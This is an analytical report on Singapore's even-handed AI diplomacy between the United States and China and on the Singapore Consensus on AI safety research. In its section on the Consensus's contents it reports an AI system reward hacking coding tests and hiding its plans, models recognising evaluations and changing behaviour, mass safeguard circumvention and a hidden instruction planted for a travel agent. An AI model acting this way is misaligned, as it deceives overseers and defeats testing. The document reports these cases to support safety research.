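The United States and China took different positions on ten of the nineteen decisions, and Singapore's position is clear on nine of those ten. Singapore sided with the United States on five: the Political Declaration, the Seoul statements, the REAIM Blueprint and the autonomous-weapons votes of 2023 and 2024. It sided with China on the Paris statement and the 2025 vote on military AI. In the 2025 votes on autonomous weapons and nuclear command, the United States voted no, China abstained and Singapore voted yes.

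The score depends heavily on the method.

| Way of counting | With the United States | With China | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine texts | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Abstention treated as halfway between yes and no | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Military texts dropped | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| UN votes dropped | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Texts of 2023 and 2024 only | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Texts of 2025 only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Seven of the nine texts are military. The other two, from Seoul and Paris, are civilian, and Singapore took the same position as the United States on one and China on the other. If Singapore also voted to appoint the UN panel, it would have matched China in two of three civilian cases. That is too few to show that Singapore leans either way on civilian AI.

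A stricter count would include only texts that Singapore put its name to, which for a UN resolution means co-sponsoring it. This excludes the nuclear text. Without any of the five UN votes, Singapore is with Washington on three texts and with Beijing on one. The American total would rise to as many as five if Singapore co-sponsored either or both of the 2023 and 2024 weapons texts, and the Chinese total would rise to two if it co-sponsored the 2025 text on military AI. Washington stays ahead in every combination because it wrote or supported most of the declarations that governments signed outside the UN in those years.

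Timing explains most of the rest. Singapore endorsed all nine texts, so the count depends on which of the two powers also endorsed them. Until the end of 2024, that was usually the United States. After Donald Trump returned to office, it was either China or neither.

The two votes on military AI come close to a controlled test of whether Singapore follows Washington, because the Netherlands and South Korea proposed similar resolutions in successive years. In 2024 the First Committee approved the first by 165 votes to 2, and the United Nations listed neither the United States nor China as voting against or abstaining. In 2025 the full Assembly adopted the second by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted no, arguing that the text could lead to centralised global control of the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). China and Singapore voted as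 they had in 2024, which suggests that Singapore was not taking its cue from Washington.

A yes vote alongside 166 other states is still weak evidence of independence. The vote on the nuclear text is more informative because governments were more divided. The text's sponsors wanted humans to keep control over nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted no. China abstained, as did Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear protection. According to the UN General Assembly record, all eleven ASEAN members voted in favour, so Singapore's vote matched those of its neighbours rather than that of the United States or China.

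### Inclusiveness, cheap signals or a military tilt

Singapore's ministers describe its habit of signing as inclusiveness. When Wong backed the Finnish and Norwegian call in September 2026, he said that the risks of AI cross borders and that governments must keep looking for practical ways to build common ground and involve more countries (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Two days later Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, spoke at a forum run by Business China, which promotes ties between Singapore and China. He argued that countries need not regulate AI in the same way, but that they need enough common ground on evaluation, safeguards, incident reporting and communication "so that competition does not become recklessness" (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026).

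Singapore endorsed an American declaration that China did not join and a Paris statement that the United States refused to sign. This has some practical use for a host, since a delegation from either country can find texts that both its own government and Singapore supported. But Singapore signs nearly every such text, so its signature doesn't show which ones it cares about.

A sceptic would say that Singapore signs because signing commits it to little. None of the nineteen decisions binds it to do anything at home, and the heaviest demands fall on others. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text of the September call, in which the signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Most of that burden would fall on American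 and Chinese firms.

But signing the call carried a diplomatic risk. Its third request is that UN members explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Ten months earlier, the United States had voted against a much milder UN text because it feared centralised control. Singapore signed anyway, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet with AI on the agenda. The only other Asian governments among the original signatories were Kazakhstan, Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, so no other government in East or Southeast Asia shared that risk at the start.

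After Singapore signed, Wong proposed at an online meeting of the signatories in late October that interested countries start a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. Nine more countries had joined by then. He compared the scheme to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. If a company's agent got past a safeguard and an engineer stopped it before it did any damage, the company would still report the episode so that developers elsewhere could check their own systems for the same weakness. The pilot, which is still only a proposal, would need a secure way to share such reports, and companies would have to admit failures that their competitors might exploit. When Singapore signed, Teo had likewise said that practical work must back up international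 cooperation, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

A Chinese official reading the list might see a military tilt. Four of Singapore's five agreements with Washington concern weapons or armed forces, and one of the four is Washington's own declaration. The list includes no military text written in Beijing. Singapore also co-hosted the 2024 REAIM summit, whose Blueprint China declined to endorse. Because Singapore hosts American forces, it could be expected to share American views on military technology.

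This reading fits the record fairly well through the end of 2024 but poorly afterward. The Blueprint, which the Biden administration endorsed, affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A year later the Trump administration voted against Mexico's resolution, which had much the same aim, while Singapore voted for it. On autonomous weapons, Washington switched from voting yes to voting no while Singapore kept voting yes. Singapore seems more attached to the texts, and to the middle-sized states that write most of them, than to the American position. Still, its defence ties probably help explain why it endorsed the Political Declaration, although few other governments in its region did.

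Low-stakes signalling and inclusiveness are harder to tell apart, because either motive would lead Singapore to sign almost every declaration. They predict different choices when signing would annoy a great power or create work. Singapore accepted some annoyance and some work in signing the September call, which gives some support to its ministers' account. But this is a single case, and Washington has not visibly penalised anyone for signing.

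### What Singapore has declined to sign

Singapore has no recorded vote against, or abstention on, any text in the table, and it has stayed out of only a few initiatives. It is not listed as a co-sponsor of the nuclear text. It also did not join Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama when they proposed, before the Geneva meeting of November 2026, that states start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. It had voted for the yearly UN resolutions encouraging talks on the subject, which is a smaller step than proposing negotiations on binding rules. The latest resolution won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

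Singapore's record on nuclear arms suggests that it matters to Singapore whether a text is legally binding. When 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore was the only state to abstain. The treaty binds its parties, and Singapore had concerns about how it would fit with existing agreements. So Singapore can hold out almost alone when a text creates legal duties. The AI declarations of 2023 to 2026 created none. WAICO's founding agreement would, and it is the only AI text on which Singapore's government has publicly said that it needs time to decide.

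## How Singapore ran the 2025 and 2026 meetings

The two ISE meetings show more about Singapore's even-handedness than its signatures on declarations, which took little work. Running a scientific meeting takes months, and the organiser makes many small choices about guests, drafts and wording that could favour one side.

### Convening, hosting, mediating and negotiating

In June 2018 Donald Trump met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, at a hotel on Singapore's resort island of Sentosa. Singapore provided security and paid about S$16 million, but it was only a host, supplying a venue and taking no part in the talks. A mediator proposes terms to the parties, as Algeria did in 1980 and 1981, when its diplomats worked between Washington and Tehran until Iran released its American hostages. A negotiator bargains for its own state and can bind it. Singapore would be negotiating if its officials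 agreed terms for joining WAICO.

Convening a meeting involves more than hosting it but less than mediating. According to IMDA, the second ISE also met on Sentosa, at the Village Hotel. This time, Singapore's officials had to organise the guest list, the agenda and the drafting as well.

Visas were an easy part of organizing the meetings because neither American nor Chinese citizens need one for a short visit to Singapore. The exemption for Chinese citizens, which allows stays of up to 30 days, began in February 2024.

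IMDA organised the 2025 meeting with support from MDDI, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. IMDA does not appear to have published what either meeting cost or whose travel it paid for. At the 2026 meeting, Teo welcomed offers to fund research projects that the Consensus prioritises, but did not name the funders. That money would pay for research after the meeting, not for the meeting itself.

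Singapore also keeps a public record of who took part. Both reports list the contributors with their employers, and the conference website has pages on individual contributors. One of these, Singapore Conference on AI's *Freya Hempleman* (2025), gives Hempleman's job in the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. Outsiders cannot find out who argued for what, however.

### From consultation draft to publication

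According to *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the first ISE began with a consultation draft by a planning committee of eight scientists. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing lists of research priorities, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Britain's safety institute and the American standards agency, NIST. All the participants then commented on the draft.

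The participants met on 26 April 2025. Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025) lists a keynote by Yoshua Bengio, followed by an hour and a half on building safe systems, an hour in small groups, an hour and a half on assessing risk and an hour on controlling systems after release. Those five hours of discussion allowed less than three minutes for each of the more than 100 participants, so anyone who wanted to change a paragraph probably did it in writing. The writers revised the text over several rounds, using written and spoken comments, and published it on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting. They very likely had a draft before the meeting, since they finished so quickly.

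Singapore held the 2025 meeting in the same week as the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference that was in the city for the first time, with some 8,500 participants (Teo, 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*). Many of the people Singapore wanted were already in town or had an employer willing to send them. A general election was a week away, so officials published the report just after the vote.

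Work on the text continued between the meetings. Concordia AI's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities* advertised a workshop in Singapore on what was working in the first edition and what was missing. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, ran the workshop with two non-profits, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, and with support from IMDA. Concordia AI held another event there in January 2026, again with IMDA's support. The programme, in SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*, included a presentation on the risk management framework of Shanghai AI Lab, a leading Chinese research laboratory.

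In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo said she hoped to update the list of priorities at the second ISE and expected systems of several interacting agents to come up. The discussions ran on 18 and 19 May 2026, though IMDA's notice also lists 17 May. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers sent the draft to a steering committee of fourteen and to all the participants, and again revised it over several rounds. They took about two months this time, and the final version came out in July with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents.

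According to the two accounts, the committee prepared the first draft in 2025 but received the draft along with everyone else in 2026. This suggests that the seven writing coordinators wrote the 2026 draft, so their identity matters more in the second edition than in the first.

### Counting the contributors

The count below uses the names listed in the two reports. It includes committee members, writing coordinators, contributors and, for 2026, the secretariat, which the 2025 report did not list. It counts each person once, under the country where their first-listed employer has its head office. Google DeepMind counts as American because Google owns it. The total is 113 people for 2025 and 120 for 2026.

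| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer's country** | | |
| United States | 44 | 34 |
| China | 15 | 22 |
| Singapore | 21 | 32 |
| Elsewhere, international or unclear | 33 | 32 |
| **Type of employer** | | |
| Universities and research institutes | 47 | 35 |
| Non-profits and think tanks | 25 | 41 |
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies | 22 | 21 |
| Companies | 19 | 23 |

The method doesn't account for nationality or where a person actually works, and a few employers are hard to assign to a country, so a difference of one or two means little. The larger changes are clear enough, with the American share falling from 39% to 28% and the Chinese share rising from 13% to 18%.

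Much of the first figure may be due to the conference calendar rather than American withdrawal. Google DeepMind had four people on the 2025 list and one on the 2026 list. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had six and then none, though two of the six returned under other employers. Institutions like these send many people to machine-learning conferences, and Singapore hosted no such conference during the week of the 2026 meeting.

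The change among companies is more striking. Eleven people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI contributed in 2025, and six people from the same companies except xAI contributed in 2026. No Chinese company was on the 2025 list. In 2026, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Ant Group and RealAI, a safety and security firm, had one contributor each, so Chinese companies had nearly as many as the American developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which make some of the best-known Chinese open-weight models, appear on neither list, although the 2026 Consensus treats the safety of such models as one of its main priorities.

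The American and Chinese governments are also unevenly represented. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, came in 2026. No American federal body appears in either year, not even the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre. The only American official on either list worked for New York City, in 2025. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on AI risk before she left the government, contributed in 2026 from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Other governments' safety institutes also had fewer people on the second list. The first had eight, from Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, and the second had four, from Britain, Japan and South Korea.

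Singapore's share of the contributors grew most. Some of the increase comes from the newly listed secretariat, and some reflects the country's plans for a testing industry. On the first day of the 2026 discussions, Teo announced a programme to accredit independent AI testers. AI Verify Foundation names six firms that had shown interest, and staff from four of them (AIDX, Knovel Engineering, Resaro and Vulcan) are among the contributors.

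Both reports state that contributors took part in their individual capacities and that their views do not necessarily reflect their employers'. An engineer from Huawei and a researcher from Anthropic can therefore endorse the same research agenda without asking their legal departments to approve the text, but their endorsement does not commit either company to it.

### Who holds the pen

The lead committee changed in much the same direction. In 2025, two of its eight members, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, worked in China. All eight stayed for 2026 and six people joined them, including Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI. Five of the fourteen members were then from Chinese institutions and four were from American ones.

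Concordia AI's role in the drafting grew the most. In 2025 it had two ordinary contributors, and none of the five writing coordinators worked for a Chinese organisation. In 2026 its staff included one of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, and a second writing coordinator, Kwan Yee Ng. Ng also sat on the seven-person secretariat with a colleague, Jonathan Lee. Four of the other five members came from IMDA and one from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit co-founded by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and committee member.

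On balance, the 2026 arrangement looks more even than the 2025 one. An American official might dislike a Beijing organisation, Concordia AI, helping to write the text, but Chinese participants could have made the same complaint about the first edition, whose coordinators came from MIT, the Canadian institute Mila and IMDA. The other two lead writers in 2026 were at Harvard and Cambridge, and every participant could comment on the draft. Concordia AI also has people who know the Chinese laboratories well and write for an international audience, and IMDA would struggle to find such people among its own staff. However, the 2026 arrangement makes the meeting depend on a few intermediaries. If political pressure on either side forced Concordia AI to withdraw, Singapore would lose writers, organisers and contacts at once.

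IMDA also became slightly more involved in the content. In 2025 two of its officials helped to coordinate the writing, but none sat on the committee. In 2026 Lee Wan Sie, who runs the AI Verify Foundation, held one of the committee's fourteen seats. This gave a government official a role in steering the text, though with one seat she could hardly have dictated the outcome.

### Two other meeting places

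American and Chinese scientists already had another forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Safe AI Forum organises. It first met in England in October 2023 and then in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Its small meetings of senior scientists have led to blunt statements. In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. No host government puts its name to these statements, so the signatories can ask governments for things that a ministry would hesitate to publish. Singapore invites a much wider group, including company engineers and safety institute staff, and has a public agency that can keep the work going between meetings. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell of Berkeley have been leading figures in the dialogues and were also on Singapore's 2026 committee.

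Unlike the Singapore meetings, the World AI Conference in Shanghai is a combined trade fair and political showcase, which the Chinese authorities have held since 2018. More than 800 companies exhibited in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang used that year's conference to propose the organisation that became WAICO. Foreign scientists speak there, and Concordia AI has run safety forums alongside the main programme. Visitors can meet far more of China's AI industry in Shanghai than in Singapore, and senior Chinese leaders attend. But because China is the host, an American company or official who appears on stage may seem to endorse Chinese policy, and staff of American developers who have to worry about export controls have good reason to stay away. Singapore can't offer them access to the premier, but nobody in Washington is likely to mistake a meeting there for a Chinese event.

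### Whether the guests already agreed

Critics of such meetings argue that organisers find consensus because they invite people who already agree, and there is some evidence for this in Singapore's case. The first draft synthesised existing safety agendas, so it started from the views of people who thought the subject important. Tegmark told Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that the Paris summit had left a "misimpression" of disagreement and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise. He evidently wanted the meeting to display agreement as well as look for it. The Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, had seven people on the 2026 list, more than any AI developer.

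Neither list includes anyone from a government or university in an ASEAN country other than Singapore. Yet *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA officials for the OECD's AI website, argues that research should take Southeast Asia's needs into account and that Singapore helps bring the region's perspectives to global platforms. Teo asked the 2026 meeting to broaden participation because many societies live with AI that a few countries build, but her own ministry could have done part of this itself.

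The participants, however, had different reasons to care about safety. OpenAI, Huawei and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems for bias and other present-day harms, would not choose the same priorities on their own. Sara Hooker, a 2026 contributor, has argued in print against regulating models by the computing power used to train them, an approach many safety advocates favour. Only 36 of the 120 people on the 2026 list had been on the 2025 list, and 17 of the 22 from Chinese organisations were new.

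The organisers answer that the text is still open to input. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes itself as a living document that welcomes views from researchers worldwide, and the IMDA officials asked governments, industry and civil society to send theirs. Tegmark and colleagues say they tried to include terms and topics from academia, industry and civil society, and do not claim their definitions are better than others. The workshop on the first edition was meant to gather views from more people, although the hosts had to approve each registration and the event page showed only 38 people going.

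All this makes it easier to comment, but it doesn't show how much the participants disagreed. The final report was meant to record points of broad consensus, so a reader can't tell which proposals were dropped from the draft or whether American and Chinese participants objected to different ones. IMDA could publish the consultation draft alongside the final report, or list the topics that failed to win enough support, without naming anyone. Either would show outsiders how much the discussion changed the draft.

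## What the Singapore Consensus says and what kind of consensus it is

The drafts of the Singapore Consensus are not public, but the final texts of both editions are. They cover only technical research on general-purpose AI, describing unsolved problems, explaining why each one matters and suggesting what to try next. The main text grew from just over 30 pages in 2025 to about 50 in 2026. The 2026 edition also has a companion report of about 30 pages on AI agents.

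### The three areas of 2025

The Singapore Consensus divides safety research into risk assessment, development and control. It proposes several layers of protection, which engineers call defence in depth, so that a later layer can catch a fault that an earlier one missed.

Risk assessment is the study of how likely and how severe a harm is, and one of its open problems is measurement. Suppose a tester gives a model 200 multiple-choice questions about honesty to find out whether it will deceive customers. A high score may only mean that the model has learned the pattern of such questions. It may not predict how the model behaves in a long conversation with an angry customer. The questions may not measure deception at all, since a model can recognise the honest answer and still give a different one in practice. The Singapore Consensus says existing tests often have all three weaknesses. With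 better measurement, people could compare systems more reliably and developers could use smaller safety margins.

Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it does it. The first step is hard because a system can follow the wording of its instructions and still defeat their purpose. In one documented case, an AI system found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and looked for solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. Researchers therefore need ways to state goals that still work when a capable system pursues them literally. Alternatively, they could build systems that stay unsure about what the user wants and keep trying to find out.

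Control research concerns systems already in use. It aims to let people notice and step in when a system misbehaves, to keep track of AI models and AI-made content as they spread, and to help institutions cope with disruption. One problem is switching a system off safely. If software is driving a lorry, for example, something else has to take over the steering first.

### What changed in 2026

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) kept the three areas and added a fourth, societal resilience, which in 2025 had been a single paragraph at the end of the control area. They argue that preventing harm is no longer enough because incidents of misuse and malfunction have increased. They suggest repairing vulnerable software faster, sharing reports of serious incidents, and improving public understanding of AI-made scams and propaganda. The new area also covers tracking models and content, incident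 response, and the infrastructure that AI agents will need. These measures can reduce the damage an unsafe model does, though they don't make the model itself safer.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus also sets three priorities in light of the past year. One is misuse, for which it cites a UNICEF finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had manipulated their images into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. In a large public competition, entrants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. But the paper says developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods, so it also calls for research into why companies fail to apply safeguards they could use.

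Another priority is open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. One response is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers removed text about biological hazards. The resulting model was over ten times more resistant to learning the material later than models whose safeguards were added after the main training. Researchers do not yet know which other dangerous abilities this works for, or how to filter training data reliably at full scale.

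The remaining priority is the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. The AI evaluator Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions. The Singapore Consensus had mentioned this only in passing a year earlier, but the problem now affects much of the risk assessment area.

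### Ten principles for AI agents

The companion report is more about practice than research. Agents can act directly on other systems, which gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake, and doubts about agents' reliability have slowed adoption at some organisations. The report sorts guidance from developers, governments and academic research into ten principles.

| Stage | Principle | Aim |
|---|---|---|
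| Design and development | Least privilege | The agent has only the access that its current task needs |
| | Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, and for whom |
| | Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what the agent did |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Testing before release is stricter for agents with more autonomy |
| | Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attacks, including attacks through its tools |
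| | Multi-agent stability | One agent's error does not spread through the others |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Operators notice and contain an agent that strays from its permitted behaviour |
| | Interruptibility | People can stop, pause or reverse what the agent does |
| | Legibility | People can understand why the agent acted as it did |
| | Human oversight | A person decides at the points that matter most |

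Under least privilege, a company's agent arranging one employee's trip to Jakarta could read her calendar for that week and spend up to a fixed sum. It could not open the payroll, and its access would end once it had booked the trip. If a fraudster hid an instruction to the agent in a hotel's web page, the agent could give away little data or money. American, Chinese and Singaporean bodies all give similar advice. Huawei's cloud business, for example, warns customers who run OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, against granting permissions with a single click to save time.

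Human oversight is harder to achieve. Suppose the same agent finds a cheap but nonrefundable ticket, so it stops and asks a manager. Singapore's framework for agents recommends such a stop before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when the agent does something unusual, and wherever the user has set a limit. But a manager who sees fifty requests a day may start to approve them without reading. Anthropic and the American AI company Perplexity described this approval fatigue to the US government as a core weakness. The companion report proposes matching the checks to the risk and relaxing them as an agent proves reliable. Anthropic's usage data give this some support, since experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often but also interrupt it more often.

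The paper calls its findings exploratory. Its principles mainly address agents that break down, are attacked or are misused. It leaves out one of the most worrying cases, an agent that works exactly as engineered but effectively pursues the wrong goal.

### Three meanings of consensus

In the strictest sense, consensus means that every member of a group accepts every statement. In a weaker sense, it means that nobody objects, as when the UN adopts a resolution without a vote. International standards bodies similarly look for the absence of sustained opposition on important points. In scientific reviews, the word often means that a few lead authors wrote a synthesis, took comments and judged what most of their colleagues would accept.

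Both editions of the Singapore Consensus are syntheses, and the writers' accounts of the process mention neither a vote nor a final approval by the contributors. A listed contributor therefore took part and did not mind being listed, but might have disliked several paragraphs. Any UN member can end a consensus by asking for a vote, but the published procedure in Singapore gave contributors no comparable power.

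The companion report identifies principles that several organisations had adopted or recommended independently, and cites the documents. Readers can check that Chinese and American bodies agree on least privilege, for example, by looking up the recommendations of China's industry ministry and the work of the American standards agency, NIST. NIST's AI testing centre sent nobody to the 2026 meeting, so its documents add official American views that were missing there. However, a company may publish guidance that it does not follow. Least privilege is also an old rule of computer security, so agreement on it is weaker evidence of cooperation on AI than agreement on a new idea would be.

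### Whether the writers rank priorities or record dissent

Despite its title, the 2025 edition of The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is largely an unranked list. It describes some problems as key or neglected but doesn't order them or estimate what any would cost to solve. The three priorities of 2026 are closer to a ranking, but they are very broad. The one on misuse alone refers the reader to three of the report's four areas.

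A note near the front of the 2026 edition sorts the research by policy field:

- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models
- loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development

For each field, Bengio and colleagues explain what is at stake, list the research that experts consider most urgent and point to the relevant sections. The lists have 35 entries in all, plus five that recur in every field. A foundation could use them to find projects that suit its field, but not to decide which to fund first.

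The note is more useful where it assesses what is holding a field back. On child safety, it describes the science as fairly mature and the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. A ministry could conclude that it should press companies to use existing detection tools before paying for new ones. On loss of control, the note calls for basic work on how to test a model that may conceal its abilities, so public research money could matter more there.

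The Singapore Consensus records little disagreement. The 2025 edition said that experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. It quoted the International AI Safety Report, which said that some experts considered it implausible within the next several years and others considered it likely. The corresponding part of the 2026 edition has no such passage. It still says that current systems lack the abilities for a full loss of control, but adds that scientists have credible fears of AI systems soon spreading online like an invasive species. It does not explain whether the experts' views had converged or the passage was cut to make room for newer evidence.

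Unlike the first edition, the 2026 edition has a conclusion. It reports a high level of agreement on the priorities but acknowledges that not all contributors agree on how to order the objectives. Both can be true if contributors agree on which problems belong on the list but not on which should come first. The 2026 edition does not describe the competing orders, so the agreement gives little help to a government that has to choose between projects.

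### What the writers left out

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus exclude research on AI policy, and the 2026 edition describes itself as "not a policy document". Neither has a section on military AI. The 2026 edition comes closest when it mentions testing whether vision models could help people misuse autonomous drones. Most of the international texts on which the United States and China have taken different positions concern weapons or armed forces, so the omission kept a divisive subject out of the discussion.

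Neither edition proposes a pause in AI development, although people from the Future of Life Institute, which called for one in 2023, contributed to both. The 2026 edition does argue that presenting AI as a race between powers serves no country's people.

The Singapore Consensus also calls for research on binding limits, including where to draw red lines and how companies or states could prove that they are keeping a commitment without revealing secrets. It does not propose a commitment or say who should enforce one. The research would still help governments prepare for an agreement, since they could hardly agree on a limit that nobody can check.

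Another omission appeared only in 2026. Tegmark and colleagues had asked for research on how to stop unwanted distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate a stronger one. Washington accuses China of doing this to American models. The 2026 main report has no passage on preventing it and does not explain the change, which came as the number of contributors from Chinese companies rose from none to five. Distillation may have seemed a commercial dispute with little bearing on safety, and other topics were also cut or shortened. But if the aim was to avoid embarrassing some of the guests, this was an obvious passage to drop.

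The Singapore Consensus does not call for limits on AI, probably more because of where its contributors work than because they include both Chinese and Americans. The senior scientists who proposed a limit on self-copying AI in Beijing in 2024 were mostly academics at a small meeting, and no government published the result. In Singapore, engineers from competing companies and officials from several governments contributed to a text that a ministry's agency helped to write. Many of them could not have signed a call for limits on their own employers, even as individuals. Research questions are safer to endorse, because people can agree that a problem needs study without agreeing on what to do about it.

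### Comparison with the International AI Safety Report

The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a complement to the International AI Safety Report and notes which chapter of that report corresponds to each research area.

| | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Review the evidence on AI capabilities, risks and safeguards | Set out the research that scientists should do next |
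| Authorship | Over 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, with full discretion over the content | Seven writing coordinators in 2026, revising after comments from a steering committee and over 100 participants |
| Government backing | 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of an advisory panel for the 2026 edition | Singapore's government organised it; officials from other governments contributed as individuals |

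The Singapore Consensus builds on the International AI Safety Report. For example, it cites the report's finding that some models recognise evaluations and change their behaviour, then suggests responses, such as removing the clues that give a test away and watching for suspicious behaviour during the test.

Others besides Bengio worked on both documents. Sören Mindermann, who helped coordinate the writing in Singapore both times, appears on the 2025 list as a member of the international report's team. Since the Singapore writers also drew on the international report, agreement between the two texts is weak evidence that separate groups of scientists reached the same conclusion.

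The Singapore Consensus has less formal government backing than the international report, which a minister can cite as a review that her government helped to commission. Its authority comes from its contributors and its host. But it didn't have to satisfy an advisory panel of dozens of governments, and Singapore can change the format and subjects with each edition. The companion report on agents came out within about two months of the meeting, while companies were still working out how to use agents safely.

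### Praise and criticism

IMDA officials, writing as organisers, praised the 2025 edition in *Strengthening global AI Safety* as "not merely a list of ideas". They argued that it gives governments and developers a shared roadmap and a common language, including for cooperation within ASEAN, and makes the OECD's general AI principles concrete. The claim about a common language is fair, because the contributors define terms that researchers use in conflicting ways, but the claim about a roadmap is weaker, because the edition doesn't show what to do first. The 2026 note on policy fields is an improvement, but it still leaves readers to choose their priorities.

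Some published criticism comes from the contributors themselves. In the conclusion of the 2026 report, they acknowledge that people from only some parts of the world drafted the text, in English, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and so have little part in the conversation. The agenda addresses part of this criticism by calling for tests of how safely models behave in many languages. But that is a single item in a long report, and more research on languages would not bring people from the missing countries into the drafting.

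The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus also warns of "safetywashing", or presenting work as safety research when it adds nothing to safety overall. Methods for supervising very capable systems carry this risk, because a company that can supervise a stronger system may decide to build one. The 2025 edition recommended research on these methods without giving this warning. The new warning gives funders a reason to ask whether a project would mainly help a developer move faster, but the 2026 edition offers no test for deciding this.

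The hardest criticism for the project to answer is that it excludes policy. Bengio's group concedes that research may not be the main bottleneck. Scientists had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone did not make companies act, and a longer list of research problems would not have changed that. The group responds by asking governments to set up transparency and reporting rules for developers, which is itself a policy recommendation. The companion report is a more practical answer because companies can apply most of its principles without waiting for new research, though it does not oblige them to.

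## Which safety research rivals can share

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus assume that American and Chinese researchers gain from working on safety together. Tegmark and colleagues used the phrase "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers would want to share widely for their own benefit. The 2026 edition more cautiously defines these areas as work on which developers can collaborate with minimal risk, with an exception for sensitive intellectual property. The difference matters because a company may have no reason to share something even when it can do so safely.

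### The argument for sharing

The argument has two stated premises and one that its supporters rarely spell out:

1. An AI accident in one country, or a misuse of AI there, can hurt people everywhere.
2. Some safety results give their owner little advantage over competitors.
3. The people who receive a shared result will use it, which makes harm less likely.

If all three hold for a particular result, each rival gives up little by sharing it and lowers its own risk.

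Harm can cross borders directly, as when a model helps someone make a pathogen or an agent breaks into foreign servers. It can also spread through public alarm, because one company's disaster may turn customers and regulators against the whole industry. But many failures stay local. If a hospital's scheduling software breaks down in Chengdu, patients there suffer, and a foreign competitor may win the next contract. The rivals' shared interest in preventing failures is therefore strongest for the gravest risks. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by the recent graduate Yaqi Li, argues that shared knowledge of the risks becomes more valuable as the two countries' AI capabilities converge, because both then face the same dangers. But convergence also makes the race closer, which gives each side more reason to guard any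 small advantage.

The argument for sharing safety research assumes, without saying so, that companies will use it, and this is its weakest premise. The 2026 paper admitted that companies had failed to apply known safeguards, and a Chinese company may ignore an American safety method as easily as an American company does.

### How far the aircraft comparison holds

Tegmark and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. The comparison fits in one respect, since Airbus has reason to want Boeing's aircraft to be safe. After a Boeing crash, some frightened passengers stop flying altogether.

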